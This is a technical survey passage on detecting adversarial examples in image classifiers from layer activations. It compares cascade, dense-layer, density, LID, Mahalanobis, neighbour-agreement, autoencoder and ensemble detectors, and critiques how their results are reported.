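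The researchers made an adversarial copy of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, mixed the copies with the originals and had the detector judge separately whether each of the 20,000 pictures had been altered. Detectability, the share of correct decisions, was above 80% for every attack that lowered the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that lowered it below 10%.

These figures give little information about how often the detector rejects clean inputs. A detectability of 80% means 4,000 wrong decisions, which is compatible with any false positive rate from 0% to 40%. The test also counts rejecting a failed attack as a correct decision.

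### Filter statistics, dense layers and paths

Li and Li began with the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, instead of whole feature maps. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to the layer's activations on 50,000 clean and 4,000 attacked pictures. The clean and attacked pictures overlapped completely in the leading directions, but in some minor directions, certain attacked pictures lay five or ten standard deviations from the average. A simple classifier built on these minor directions separated attacked from clean pictures with more than 99% accuracy.

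Li and Li abandoned this detector. The minor directions contribute almost nothing to the label, so an attacker who knew of the defence could erase the traces there without weakening the attack.

Li and Li instead used the convolutional layers, summarising each filter's output with six numbers: the minimum, the maximum, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and one value derived from principal component analysis. In the first layer of VGG-16, this reduces 64 maps of 224 × 224 values, about 3.2 million numbers, to 384. A detector with so few inputs can learn from few examples, and they trained theirs on only 2,000 attacked pictures.

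Their detector is a cascade with one stage per convolutional layer. Each stage is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. The first stage uses statistics from the first layer to accept pictures that are clearly clean. The rest go on to the second stage, which also uses statistics from the second layer, and so on. The system rejects a picture only if no stage accepts it. In early experiments on VGG-16, the first layer was enough to clear more than 80% of clean pictures, so later stages could train on the difficult ones.

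Each stage also misses some attacks. Li and Li set the thresholds to keep 98% of attacked pictures at each VGG-16 stage, but nine such stages in a row keep only about 83%. Adding stages reduces false alarms in the same way but increases the number of missed attacks.

Sperl and colleagues' method, Dense-Layer Analysis, uses only the activations of dense (fully connected) layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. These layers usually come at the end of the network. The method joins their activations into one long list and feeds it to an "alarm model", a plain neural network with five hidden layers. It needs no hand-designed statistics. The method has also been applied outside image recognition, and in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, Sperl (2023) reports F1 scores of 0.97 on film reviews and 0.86 on speech recordings.

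The F1 score combines recall, which is the true positive rate, with precision, the share of rejected inputs that really are adversarial:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The alarm models detected the fast gradient sign method, BIM and PGD with F1 scores of about 0.99 on MNIST but only 0.82 to 0.85 on CIFAR-10. On an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, a detector that rejects everything has an F1 score of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

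The two accounts of the method give different false positive rates. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 tests, the 2019 paper reports that the detectors had a false positive rate of 22% and missed 16% of attacks, while the 2023 thesis reports 14% and 21%. The F1 scores are almost the same in both and, combined with the accuracies published in 2019, fit the 2019 rates, so 22% is the safer figure to assume. The alarm model outputs the more probable of its two answers, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5. A defender who finds 22% too high would have to add an adjustable threshold.

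In its current form, Dense-Layer Analysis can't protect a network that has no dense layers. Sperl suggests adding dense layers, running a substitute network that has them, or reading the activations of all hidden layers instead.

Other detectors track a picture's activations from layer to layer. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) averages the activations of each class's training pictures after every block of a ResNet. Together, the averages for one class form its typical path through the network. The detector compares a new picture's path with these class paths and applies a threshold to their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

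If a classifier labels a picture as a truck, the picture's activations should resemble those of other trucks at every layer. An attacked picture of a car might instead have activations like those of other cars through most of the network and like those of trucks only near the end. This sequence would look odd even though the activations at each layer would look normal on their own.

A path detector can also record a picture's distance to every class average at every block and pass the sequence to a network trained to recognize sequences from attacked pictures. With 16 blocks and 1,000 ImageNet classes, the sequence contains 16,000 distances, so the network needs many training examples. Eshete tests the activation graphs of *NeuroTrace* on both malware and image classifiers. By contrast, Yun and colleagues train their layer-to-layer detector only on clean pictures, so they don't have to choose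 which attacks to include.

### Which layers to read

Early layers preserve fine spatial detail, so a faint pattern of pixel changes may still be visible there. Late layers are closer to the predicted label, so they show more of the attack's effect on it. Metzen and colleagues detected the fast gradient sign method and BIM best at depth 2, where the ResNet has extracted somewhat abstract features but its feature maps are still full size. They detected DeepFool best at the deepest position.

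The best depth also depends on the classifier. Li and Li trained detectors on single layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and shallower network, and compared them with the cascade. The table gives their accuracy on L-BFGS attacks.

| Network | Earliest layer | Best single layer | Deepest layer read | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.5% | 79.0% (the deepest) | 79.0% | 83.4% |
| VGG-16 | 72.1% | 84.1% (the second) | 74.3% | 90.7% |

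The detector's accuracy rose steadily with depth in AlexNet, but in VGG-16 it peaked at the second layer and then fell. Using the best AlexNet position in VGG-16 would have lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, so it makes sense to test several depths on validation images. Accuracy close to chance is a sign of a badly chosen layer.

The accuracy of guessing depends on the test set, though. Li and Li set aside 5,000 clean and 2,000 attacked pictures. If their accuracies cover all 7,000, a detector that labeled every picture clean would be right 71% of the time.

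The cascade beat the best single layer on both networks, which is the main argument for reading several layers. But every extra layer adds inputs, and a detector with many inputs and few examples may memorise its training set and then do much better on training pictures than on held-out ones. A detector that is too small for its inputs does poorly on both. Sperl and colleagues used the same alarm model for every classifier to show that the method needs little tuning, and they acknowledge that the model was sometimes too simple.

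### Which attack to train on, and how strong

A deployed detector will be exposed to attacks it wasn't trained on. Metzen and colleagues tested how well their detectors, each trained on one attack, detect other attacks, using a VGG-16 classifier and ten ImageNet classes. Each column of the table is a detector trained on one attack, and each row is an attack used in the test.

| Attack in the test | Trained on fast gradient sign | Trained on BIM, L∞ | Trained on BIM, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L∞ |
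|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 89% | 88% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| BIM, L∞ | 84% | 87% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| BIM, L2 | 66% | 74% | 90% | 88% | 87% |

The fast gradient sign method produces training examples with the least computation, but the detector trained on it dropped to 66% on the L2 version of BIM. The detector trained on L∞ DeepFool did well on all three attacks. Each figure comes from only 500 test pictures and their copies, so differences of one or two points mean little.

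On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalize well to other attacks. This may be partly because the researchers attached these detectors at depth 4 and the others at depth 2, which suits the other attacks better. Detectors trained on BIM generalized fairly well to DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, so BIM is a reasonable choice if the defender can train on only one attack.

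Attacks look more alike in the dense layers. On one of Sperl and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, an alarm model trained on the fast gradient sign method had an F1 score of 0.84 on PGD, the same as an alarm model trained on PGD. The dense layers may mostly reflect the switch to a wrong class, which every successful attack causes. But alarm models trained on these simpler attacks scored below 0.5 on the Carlini–Wagner attack.

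Li and Li report that their cascade, trained only on L-BFGS pictures, reached 97.3% on images made by an evolutionary algorithm. This is weak evidence that the cascade can handle new attacks, because the evolved images' statistics differ far more from those of clean pictures than the training attacks' did. The evolved images are unrecognisable to a person rather than slightly altered photographs.

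Training a detector on many attacks at once can sharply raise its false positives. Sperl and colleagues trained one alarm model on all their attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, it had an accuracy of 71% and an F1 score of 0.77 against each of several attacks. For an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures, that works out to catching about 98% of the attacks and rejecting about 57% of the clean pictures. This is probably because the training set included several attacked copies of each picture, which taught the model that most inputs are attacks. Giving clean pictures more weight in the loss corrects for this imbalance.

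The strength of the training attack matters as much as its type. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on small changes to the input work reasonably well on larger ones, but detectors trained on large changes do badly on small ones. A detector trained only on strong attacks will therefore perform very well at that strength and close to randomly at lower strengths. When they compared attack types, they used the smallest attack strength ε that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

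The attacks should also target the classifier that needs protection. Sperl trained some alarm models on attacks made for a different network, keeping only the examples that also fooled the protected one. This worked on MNIST, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.97 against a mix of attacks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet the score was 0.57, which is worse than rejecting every input when half are clean and half are adversarial.

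If the clean half of the training set contains only undistorted pictures, the detector may learn to recognise noise of any kind. Sperl and colleagues tested this by adding harmless noise of the same size as the attacks to some clean test pictures. The F1 score for detecting the fast gradient sign method fell from 0.99 to 0.90 on MNIST and from 0.82 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10, so the alarm models were responding to more than noise, though noise did cause some errors. Including noisy, cropped or compressed clean pictures in the training set could reduce these errors.

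### When training gets stuck

If the training attack is too weak, the detector may learn nothing. On the ten ImageNet classes, Metzen and colleagues limited the L2 version of BIM to perturbations of size at most 400, or about 1.6 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. After 500 passes through the training data, the detector still did no better than chance.

Even such small changes leave a trace in the activations. A detector trained on the same attack with a limit of 1,200 was right 78% of the time on the weaker version, so the earlier failure came from the training. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a different depth, detector structure or optimiser setting might help. Another option is to train on the stronger attack first and then continue on the weaker one.

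A loss that stays near 0.69 on a balanced training set is the clearest sign of this failure. Running the training several times from different random starting weights can also show whether the result depends on luck. If one run succeeds and another ends at chance level, a report should give all the runs instead of only the best.

### Why a detector belongs to one classifier

The activations a detector takes as input have no fixed meaning outside the network that produces them. Suppose the 5th feature map in some layer responds to wheels and the 17th to fur. Swapping the two maps, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves every label unchanged, but the detector now receives responses to fur where it was trained on responses to wheels. Two training runs of the same design generally arrange their features differently, so even retraining a classifier on the same pictures can make its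 detector useless.

The activations of a classifier with a different design may not match the detector's input size. The last group of blocks in ResNet-18 produces 512 feature maps, while the last convolutional layer of MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, produces 1,280. The defender would normally have to repeat the whole procedure, starting with new attacks on the new classifier.

### Moving a detector to a new network

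Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *GraphRectify* (October 2026) is meant to save part of this work by splitting the detector into an interface, which depends on the classifier, and a core, which the defender can reuse.

On the old classifier, the interface reads four layers. It averages each feature map into one number and converts each layer's averages into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. The core compares the four nodes, links those that point in similar directions, and passes information between linked nodes twice. A small network then uses the result to estimate the probability that the input is adversarial. The researchers train the interface and core together on clean pictures and PGD attacks.

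When a new classifier arrives, they freeze the core and train a new interface on attacks against the new network. Converting the new activations into lists of 128 numbers makes them fit, but they may still follow a different pattern from the one that the core learned. Each picture therefore also passes through the old classifier, and a small network called a rectifier uses the old node as a reference to correct the new one:

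corrected node = new node + 0.1 × tanh(R(new node, old node))

R is the rectifier's output, and tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the correction can change each entry of the node by at most 0.1. The old classifier does not output a decision, but it has to keep running for as long as the detector is in use, which adds a full pass through a second network for every picture.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested moving the detector from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2. They used CIFAR-10, STL-10 (photographs of objects, with fewer labelled examples) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and attacks designed to account for the detector. The average AUROC was 0.877 for the moved detector and 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. It was 0.819 without the rectifier, or with a rectifier that had no access to the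 old nodes.

Without adaptation, the old detector scored 0.299 on the new network, far below chance. *GraphRectify* attributes this to the mismatch between the two networks' activations. The attacks probably contributed too, because they were designed to make altered pictures look clean to the detector, and an unadapted detector has little defense against them.

The benefit depended on how much of the training data was available for the new classifier.

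| Share of training data used | Trained from scratch, AUROC | Moved detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| 5% | 0.850 | 0.878 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.903 |
| 25% | 0.854 | 0.918 |
| 100% | 0.850 | 0.918 |

Training from scratch was better with 1% of the data. This somewhat weakens the case for reusing an old detector, since defenders would most want to do so when examples are scarce. Most of the average gain came from SVHN, where the reused detector reached 0.938, compared with 0.819 for one trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 the scores were closer, at 0.915 and 0.897, and on STL-10 training from scratch was slightly better on average.

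The detectors trained from scratch stopped improving beyond 5% of the data, probably because their training was short. On CIFAR-10 they trained for five rounds of at most 20 batches, with 128 pictures per batch, so they saw at most 12,800 of the 42,000 available pictures. The moved detector had the same limit, but its core had already trained on the old network. Longer training from scratch may close some of the gap.

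*GraphRectify* reports no false positive rate. It gives AUROC and the share of correct decisions at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which was 70.8% for the moved detector and 66.5% for one trained from scratch. If half of the test inputs were clean, the moved detector's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 58%. The new classifiers labelled 85% of clean pictures correctly before any rejection, but the published figures don't show how much of that accuracy would remain with the detector switched on. Anyone who moves a detector this way should run fresh clean pictures through the new classifier and reset the threshold.

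## Scoring activations by their distance from clean data

A detector trained on known attacks may miss attacks that its training set left out. Defenders can instead run the classifier's clean training pictures through the network and fit a statistical model to their activations. They then score each new picture by how poorly its activations fit the model, and flag those that fit badly.

These methods assume that photographs of real objects occupy only a thin, curved region of the space of possible pictures, called the data manifold. Most combinations of 3,072 pixel values fall outside it and look like static. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assume that an attack changes a picture in ways that carry no meaning and so pushes it off the manifold. A distance score will detect the altered picture if it ends up far from the clean pictures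 of the class the network now assigns it. Distance alone may not be enough if the picture ends up close to them, either in a small pocket that the network labels wrongly or right next to the decision boundary.

### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues measure how crowded the space around a picture's activations is. For a picture x that the classifier labels t, they compute

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

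The sum runs over all training pictures xᵢ of class t. φ(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training picture's contribution shrinks with distance. A training picture at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, one at 2σ adds 0.02, and one at 3σ adds 0.0001. The score is therefore a soft count of nearby training pictures with the same label, and the detector rejects pictures with a low score. If some classes have fewer training pictures than others, the defender should divide each sum by the number of training pictures in its class, because otherwise pictures from rare classes will always get low scores.

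The researchers chose the last hidden layer because they expected each class to form a simpler shape there than among the raw pixels. If the bandwidth is too small, the density has gaps between the training pictures and clean pictures fall into them, while if it is too large, the density becomes so smooth that attacked pictures no longer stand out. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tuned this score to compare it with their own in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. The best bandwidth was 3.79 on MNIST and 0.26 on CIFAR-10, so a value that suits one network may be useless on another.

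To check the idea, Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of a BIM attack. The density for the original class fell while that for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed. On CIFAR-10, 76% of attacked images had a lower density than their originals when BIM stopped at the first wrong label, and 99% did when it continued well past the boundary. On MNIST, the figures were 98% and 91%, respectively.

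They paired the density with a second signal, dropout uncertainty. The detector runs the picture through the network 50 times, switching off random units each time, and measures how much the output varies. The two signals can fail on different attacks. When BIM continued past the boundary on CIFAR-10, the uncertainty rose for only 4% of the pictures. Together, the two signals reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN across all the attacks tested.

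### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie along a line, doubling the search radius finds twice as many. On a flat sheet it finds four times as many, and in a solid block eight times. The growth rate therefore indicates how many dimensions the data fill around a given point. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates this from the distances r₁ to r_k between a picture's activations and their k nearest neighbours:

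LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Suppose a picture has four neighbours, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 average −0.59, so the LID is 1.7. For neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.12 and the LID is 8.5. Multiplying all the distances by ten would change neither result, because the LID depends only on their ratios. A picture far from all clean data can therefore have a lower LID than one close to clean data.

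Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can distinguish points that have the same density. Ma and colleagues constructed a normal point and an adversarial point that each had 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92. The LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

The method assumes that attacked pictures have higher values than clean ones. An attack can usually change every pixel, so it can move a picture in many directions in which clean pictures don't vary. The attacked picture's nearest neighbours are likely to come from several parts of the data manifold, and together these neighbours spread over more dimensions than any one part does.

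The detector works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 100 clean training pictures.
2. Run the batch and the new picture through the classifier.
3. At every layer, find the new picture's nearest neighbours in the batch (20 for CIFAR-10) and compute the LID.
4. Combine the layers' values into a probability that the picture is adversarial.

The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, counting pooling and dropout steps, so the detector received 26 numbers per picture. Attacked pictures became distinguishable only at the dense layers near the end, and most clearly at the softmax output. Estimates from only 100 reference pictures are noisy, and using 1,000 improved detection. If a defender draws a new batch for every input, the same picture is also likely to get somewhat different scores each time.

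Two findings limit what the published results support. In the published algorithm, the reference batch for an attacked picture includes its clean original, which a deployed detector would not have. A fairer test would use unrelated clean pictures. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also found the score ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker made the adversarial examples on a different network.

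### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Lee and colleagues compute the average activations μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The score of a picture with activations f is its squared distance to the nearest class average:

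M = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so in their paper high values mean clean.

An invented example with two activations shows the effect. In clean truck pictures both average 10, each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together:

Σ = [5 4; 4 5] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/9) · [5 −4; −4 5]

Picture A has activations (13, 13) and picture B has (13, 7). They differ from the average by (3, 3) and (3, −3), so both are at an ordinary distance of √18, or 4.24. Their Mahalanobis scores are

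A: (5·9 − 2·4·9 + 5·9) / 9 = 2

B: (5·9 + 2·4·9 + 5·9) / 9 = 18

Clean activations have a variance of 9 along the diagonal on which both values rise together, where A lies, and a variance of only 1 across it, where B lies. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 5.99 rejects 5% of clean pictures. About 37% of clean pictures would score higher than A, which the detector accepts, but only about one in 8,000 would score higher than B, which it flags. Checking each activation separately would miss B, because each of its values is only 1.3 standard deviations from the average, the same as in A.

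For a real network, the procedure has more steps:

1. Average each feature map into one number, which turns a layer with 512 maps into 512 numbers.
2. Compute the class averages and the shared covariance from the training pictures, separately for each layer.
3. For a new picture, find the nearest class at each layer.
4. Change the picture slightly in the direction that brings it closer to that class, and compute the score again.
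5. Combine the scores of all layers.

Lee and colleagues measured what the last two steps add by giving a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers, which are unfamiliar inputs rather than attacks. The final layer alone had an AUROC of 0.939. Changing the picture raised this to 0.983, using several layers raised it to 0.984, and doing both gave 0.991. The fourth step takes a lot of computation because the detector has to compute gradients for every picture.

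The score uses the nearest class, even if the classifier predicts a different one. If an attacked truck picture is labeled "car" but its middle-layer activations still resemble those of trucks, its score in those layers will be normal. A score computed for the predicted class, as in the kernel density method, could detect the mismatch.

### Why the Mahalanobis score works

The formula assumes that the activations of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that, under this assumption, choosing the most probable class gives a classifier of the same form as softmax. They also found that assigning each picture to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own predictions.

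Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, consider the assumption implausible. A softmax classifier depends largely on the direction of the final activations, so the classes spread out from the centre like rays, each with its own orientation. A single covariance can't describe them all. To find out why the score works anyway, they wrote it as a sum over principal components, the directions that principal component analysis finds:

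M = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here yᵢ is how far the picture lies from the class average along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of clean pictures in that direction. Where λᵢ is small, even a small deviation adds a lot to the score.

The researchers split the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's final features into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503. The table compares how well each group works for classifying CIFAR-10 pictures and for detecting house numbers.

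| Directions used | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The directions that determine the label are therefore less useful for detection than the others. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a version that ignores the classes and measures the distance to a single overall average. This version stayed within one percentage point of the original against the fast gradient sign method and BIM in all six combinations of network and dataset, but it lost more against DeepFool in some of them.

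This explanation also suggests that the Mahalanobis score is vulnerable, because it depends heavily on minor directions and an attacker can erase the signal there. Li and Li abandoned their first detector because of the same objection.

### Neighbours with the same label

A detector can also check whether the training pictures most similar to an input have the label that the classifier chose. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, retrieve the k training pictures whose activations are closest to those of the new picture and compute

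s = Σ wᵢ · [neighbour i has the predicted label] / Σ wᵢ

The bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. With equal weights wᵢ, s is the share of neighbours that agree with the classifier. The researchers also tried weighting neighbours by rank (1/i) and by distance (1/d²), but this made little difference in their best configuration. The detector rejects inputs with a low s. In their paper, "positive" means non-adversarial.

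The method assumes that an attack changes the label without making the picture's intermediate activations resemble those of the new class. It assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, but the defender has to store the activations of the whole training set and search them for every input. Storing 256 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures takes about 1.3 gigabytes.

Carrara and colleagues used 1,000 neighbours on OverFeat, an early ImageNet network. Even clean pictures often had low scores, because a picture of one dog breed has many neighbours from other breeds, and so the useful thresholds were low too. A threshold of about 0.002, or two agreeing neighbours in 1,000 if all count equally, kept more than 98% of correctly classified clean pictures and rejected more than half of the L-BFGS attacks.

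How the activations were prepared mattered more than the weighting. At the last convolutional stage, plain distances were about 70% accurate at the threshold where both error rates were equal. Accuracy rose to 85% when the researchers reduced the activations to 256 principal components and whitened them, rescaling every component to the same variance. Ordinary distance after whitening is the same as Mahalanobis distance with a single covariance for all classes, so this gain fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation. In the dense layers, however, the same treatment lowered accuracy from 82% to 75%.

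The method worked best at a layer before the last. On the newer InceptionV3 network, accuracy against an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method was 85% at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the modules tested, but only 53% at the final one. By the final layer, the attack had moved the activations towards the wrong class, so the neighbours' labels matched the wrong label.

The method also failed when the true and the wrong class looked alike, for instance when an attack made the network classify a jeep as a pickup truck. These tests used attacks aimed at randomly chosen classes, which seldom resemble the original. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, including a similar one, so it would probably be harder to detect.

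### Autoencoders at several layers

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to restore the original. If it has trained only on clean activations, it should restore those well and unusual ones badly. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, train one autoencoder at the end of each main block of the classifier and take two numbers from each:

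reconstruction error = ‖z − D(E(z))‖² and latent norm = ‖E(z)‖

Here z is the layer's activations, the encoder E compresses them, and the decoder D reconstructs them. The reconstruction error estimates how far the activations are from the clean manifold, and the latent norm estimates how unusual their position along the manifold is. These autoencoders treat each layer separately, whereas the reconstructions in Yun and colleagues' detector do not.

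The method assumes that attacks mainly push activations away from the manifold rather than along it. Wójcik and colleagues tested this by gradually increasing the size of several attacks. The reconstruction error grew more than the latent norm and was also more useful for detection.

They expected the attack to be easier to detect in later layers, because each layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. If every layer doubled it, a difference of 0.01 would become 0.32 after five layers. The fast gradient sign method was already detectable after the first block. Stronger attacks, including PGD, kept the activations close to normal through more layers and were easiest to detect in the last ones.

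### Combining layers, and where attacks come back in

No single layer is best for all attacks, so most of these detectors score several and combine the results. The usual tool is logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + β_L s_L)))

where s₁ to s_L are the layers' scores and p is the probability that the input is adversarial. Fitting the weights β requires examples of both kinds. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. But the defender now needs attacked pictures, which the idea of modelling only clean data was supposed to make unnecessary.

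| Score | Learned from clean pictures | Chosen with attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | The density | The weights for density and dropout uncertainty |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Reference activations | The number of neighbours and the layer weights |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class averages and covariance | The layer weights and the size of the input change |
| Neighbour agreement | Stored activations | The threshold behind the published accuracies |
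| Autoencoders | The autoencoders | The final classifier, in one of two versions |

The papers' descriptions can obscure their use of adversarial examples. Feinman and colleagues call their method oblivious to the attack and criticise Metzen and colleagues' detector for needing adversarial training examples. Their density score alone needs none, but the combined detector, which produced their main results, learned its two weights from pictures attacked with all the methods in the test. Lee and colleagues write that they can tune their method on normal training data alone, but in the experiment behind this statement they also used copies of that data attacked with the fast gradient sign method. Readers who see "unsupervised" or "attack-agnostic" should therefore check which data was used to choose every weight and setting, including the layer.

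Wójcik and colleagues report results for two versions of their detector. One trains a support vector machine on clean and attacked pictures. The other trains an isolation forest on clean pictures only. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats points that a few splits can separate from the rest as unusual. The table averages the published AUROCs over two network designs and three datasets.

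| Attack | Trained with this attack | Trained on clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| BIM | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The drop was even larger for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The first version also used more detailed inputs, but reducing them to the same two numbers per layer lowered its average AUROC by only 0.01, so most of the difference comes from knowing the attack.

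Weights fitted to one attack can also be wrong for another. Lee and colleagues tested a detector that combines kernel density with the classifier's confidence, using a DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-10. The detector's AUROC on BIM was 0.97 when it was trained on BIM, but 0.03 when it was trained on the fast gradient sign method, meaning that it ranked almost every attacked picture as cleaner than almost every clean one. It had probably learned to treat high confidence as a sign of a clean picture, because fast-gradient-sign pictures tend to have low confidence, whereas BIM produces very confident errors. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC barely changed under the same conditions, falling from 0.998 to 0.995.

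### What ENAD gains by joining different scores

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) found in *Unity is strength* that many attacks set off one detector but not another. Their ensemble, ENAD, therefore combines Mahalanobis distance, LID and a one-class support vector machine. The support vector machine draws a boundary around the clean activations and measures how far inside or outside it a new picture's activations fall. ENAD computes all three scores at each of four layers and feeds the resulting 12 numbers into one logistic regression.

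The one-class machine draws its boundary from clean pictures, but the researchers measured accuracy on both clean and attacked examples to choose the two settings that control how tightly the boundary fits.

They tested ENAD on 24 combinations of two networks, three datasets and four attacks. It had the highest AUROC in 22 of them, including one tie. On average, its AUROC was only 0.01 higher than that of the best single score for each combination, with the largest improvements on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner inputs. On the fast gradient sign method, the best single score always had an AUROC above 0.99, which left little room for improvement. A defender doesn't know in advance which single score will be best, so the practical benefit may be somewhat larger than the average suggests.

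The advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted everything on the fast gradient sign method and tested on the other three attacks. ENAD was best in only 7 of 18 combinations, while the one-class machine alone was best in 9. ENAD's worst failure was on BIM with DenseNet and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, where it fell to 0.60 while the Mahalanobis score alone reached 0.98. LID scored only 0.31 on this combination and probably lowered the ensemble's score, because the logistic regression had learned to rely on it from the training attack.

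Craighero and colleagues suggest voting or averaging as alternatives to learned weights. A simple version would express each score in standard deviations from its average on clean pictures, then average these scores. This would need no attacked pictures, but useless scores would count as much as useful ones. ENAD takes about as long to run as its three detectors together, and the one-class machine accounts for most of that time.

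### Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents MACS, a method that combines layers without using attacked pictures. MACS estimates the likely classes from the activations at each layer and compares the resulting sequence with the usual one for the predicted label. Like the path detectors described earlier, it assumes that clean pictures of a class pass through the network in a similar way.

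MACS prepares its reference data from the training pictures:

1. At each chosen layer, reduce the activations to a short list of numbers. The method finds the input directions with the most effect on the layer's output by decomposing the layer's weight matrix, and keeps only those.
2. Group the shortened activations into clusters, and record what share of each cluster's pictures belongs to each class.
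3. For every picture, turn its cluster membership into class probabilities at each layer, and place these side by side in a table.
4. For each class, average the tables of pictures that the network classified correctly and confidently.

Suppose that at some layer one cluster contains 70% trucks and 30% cars, and another contains 10% trucks, 20% cars and 70% ships. A picture that belongs 90% to the first cluster and 10% to the second gets probabilities of 64% for "truck", 29% for "car" and 7% for "ship". If most layers give similar results but the classifier labels the picture "car", the picture's table of probabilities will be a poor match for the average table for cars. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so a low score makes the label suspect.

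The researchers chose the number of clusters and the length of the shortened lists by how well each layer's probabilities predicted the correct labels. The table gives the AUROC for two CIFAR-100 classifiers, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The Mahalanobis detector in this comparison was trained on attacks other than the one it was tested on. Feature squeezing, an older method, compares the network's output for the original picture with its outputs for filtered copies.

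| Method | VGG-16, BIM | VGG-16, PGD | ViT-B/16, BIM | ViT-B/16, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

MACS has no clear lead in detection. Feature squeezing was better on VGG-16, and the Mahalanobis detector was better on PGD with both networks. All three did far better than the softmax probability, which is close to chance here because BIM and PGD make the classifier confident in its wrong answers. The stronger argument for MACS is its speed. It adds 2.8 times the classifier's own running time on VGG-16 and about 0.95 times on the transformer, compared with 25 and 47 times for the Mahalanobis detector and about 290 and 180 times for feature squeezing.

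MACS first shortens the activations to address a problem that affects every distance score. Capelli and colleagues state that layers in modern networks can easily have more than a million activations and that this harms distance-based methods such as clustering. They don't test the claim, but it is plausible. If points are random, with independent and normally distributed coordinates, the squared distances between pairs have a standard deviation of about 14% of their average with 100 coordinates, but only 0.14% with a million. Near and far neighbours then become almost impossible to tell apart. The effect is weaker for real activations because they are correlated and so behave as if they had fewer dimensions.

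The Mahalanobis distance is also hard to compute for wide layers. The first layer of VGG-16 has 3.2 million activations, so its covariance matrix would have about 5 trillion distinct entries. With 50,000 training pictures, the measured variance would be exactly zero in most directions, and the formula divides by that variance.

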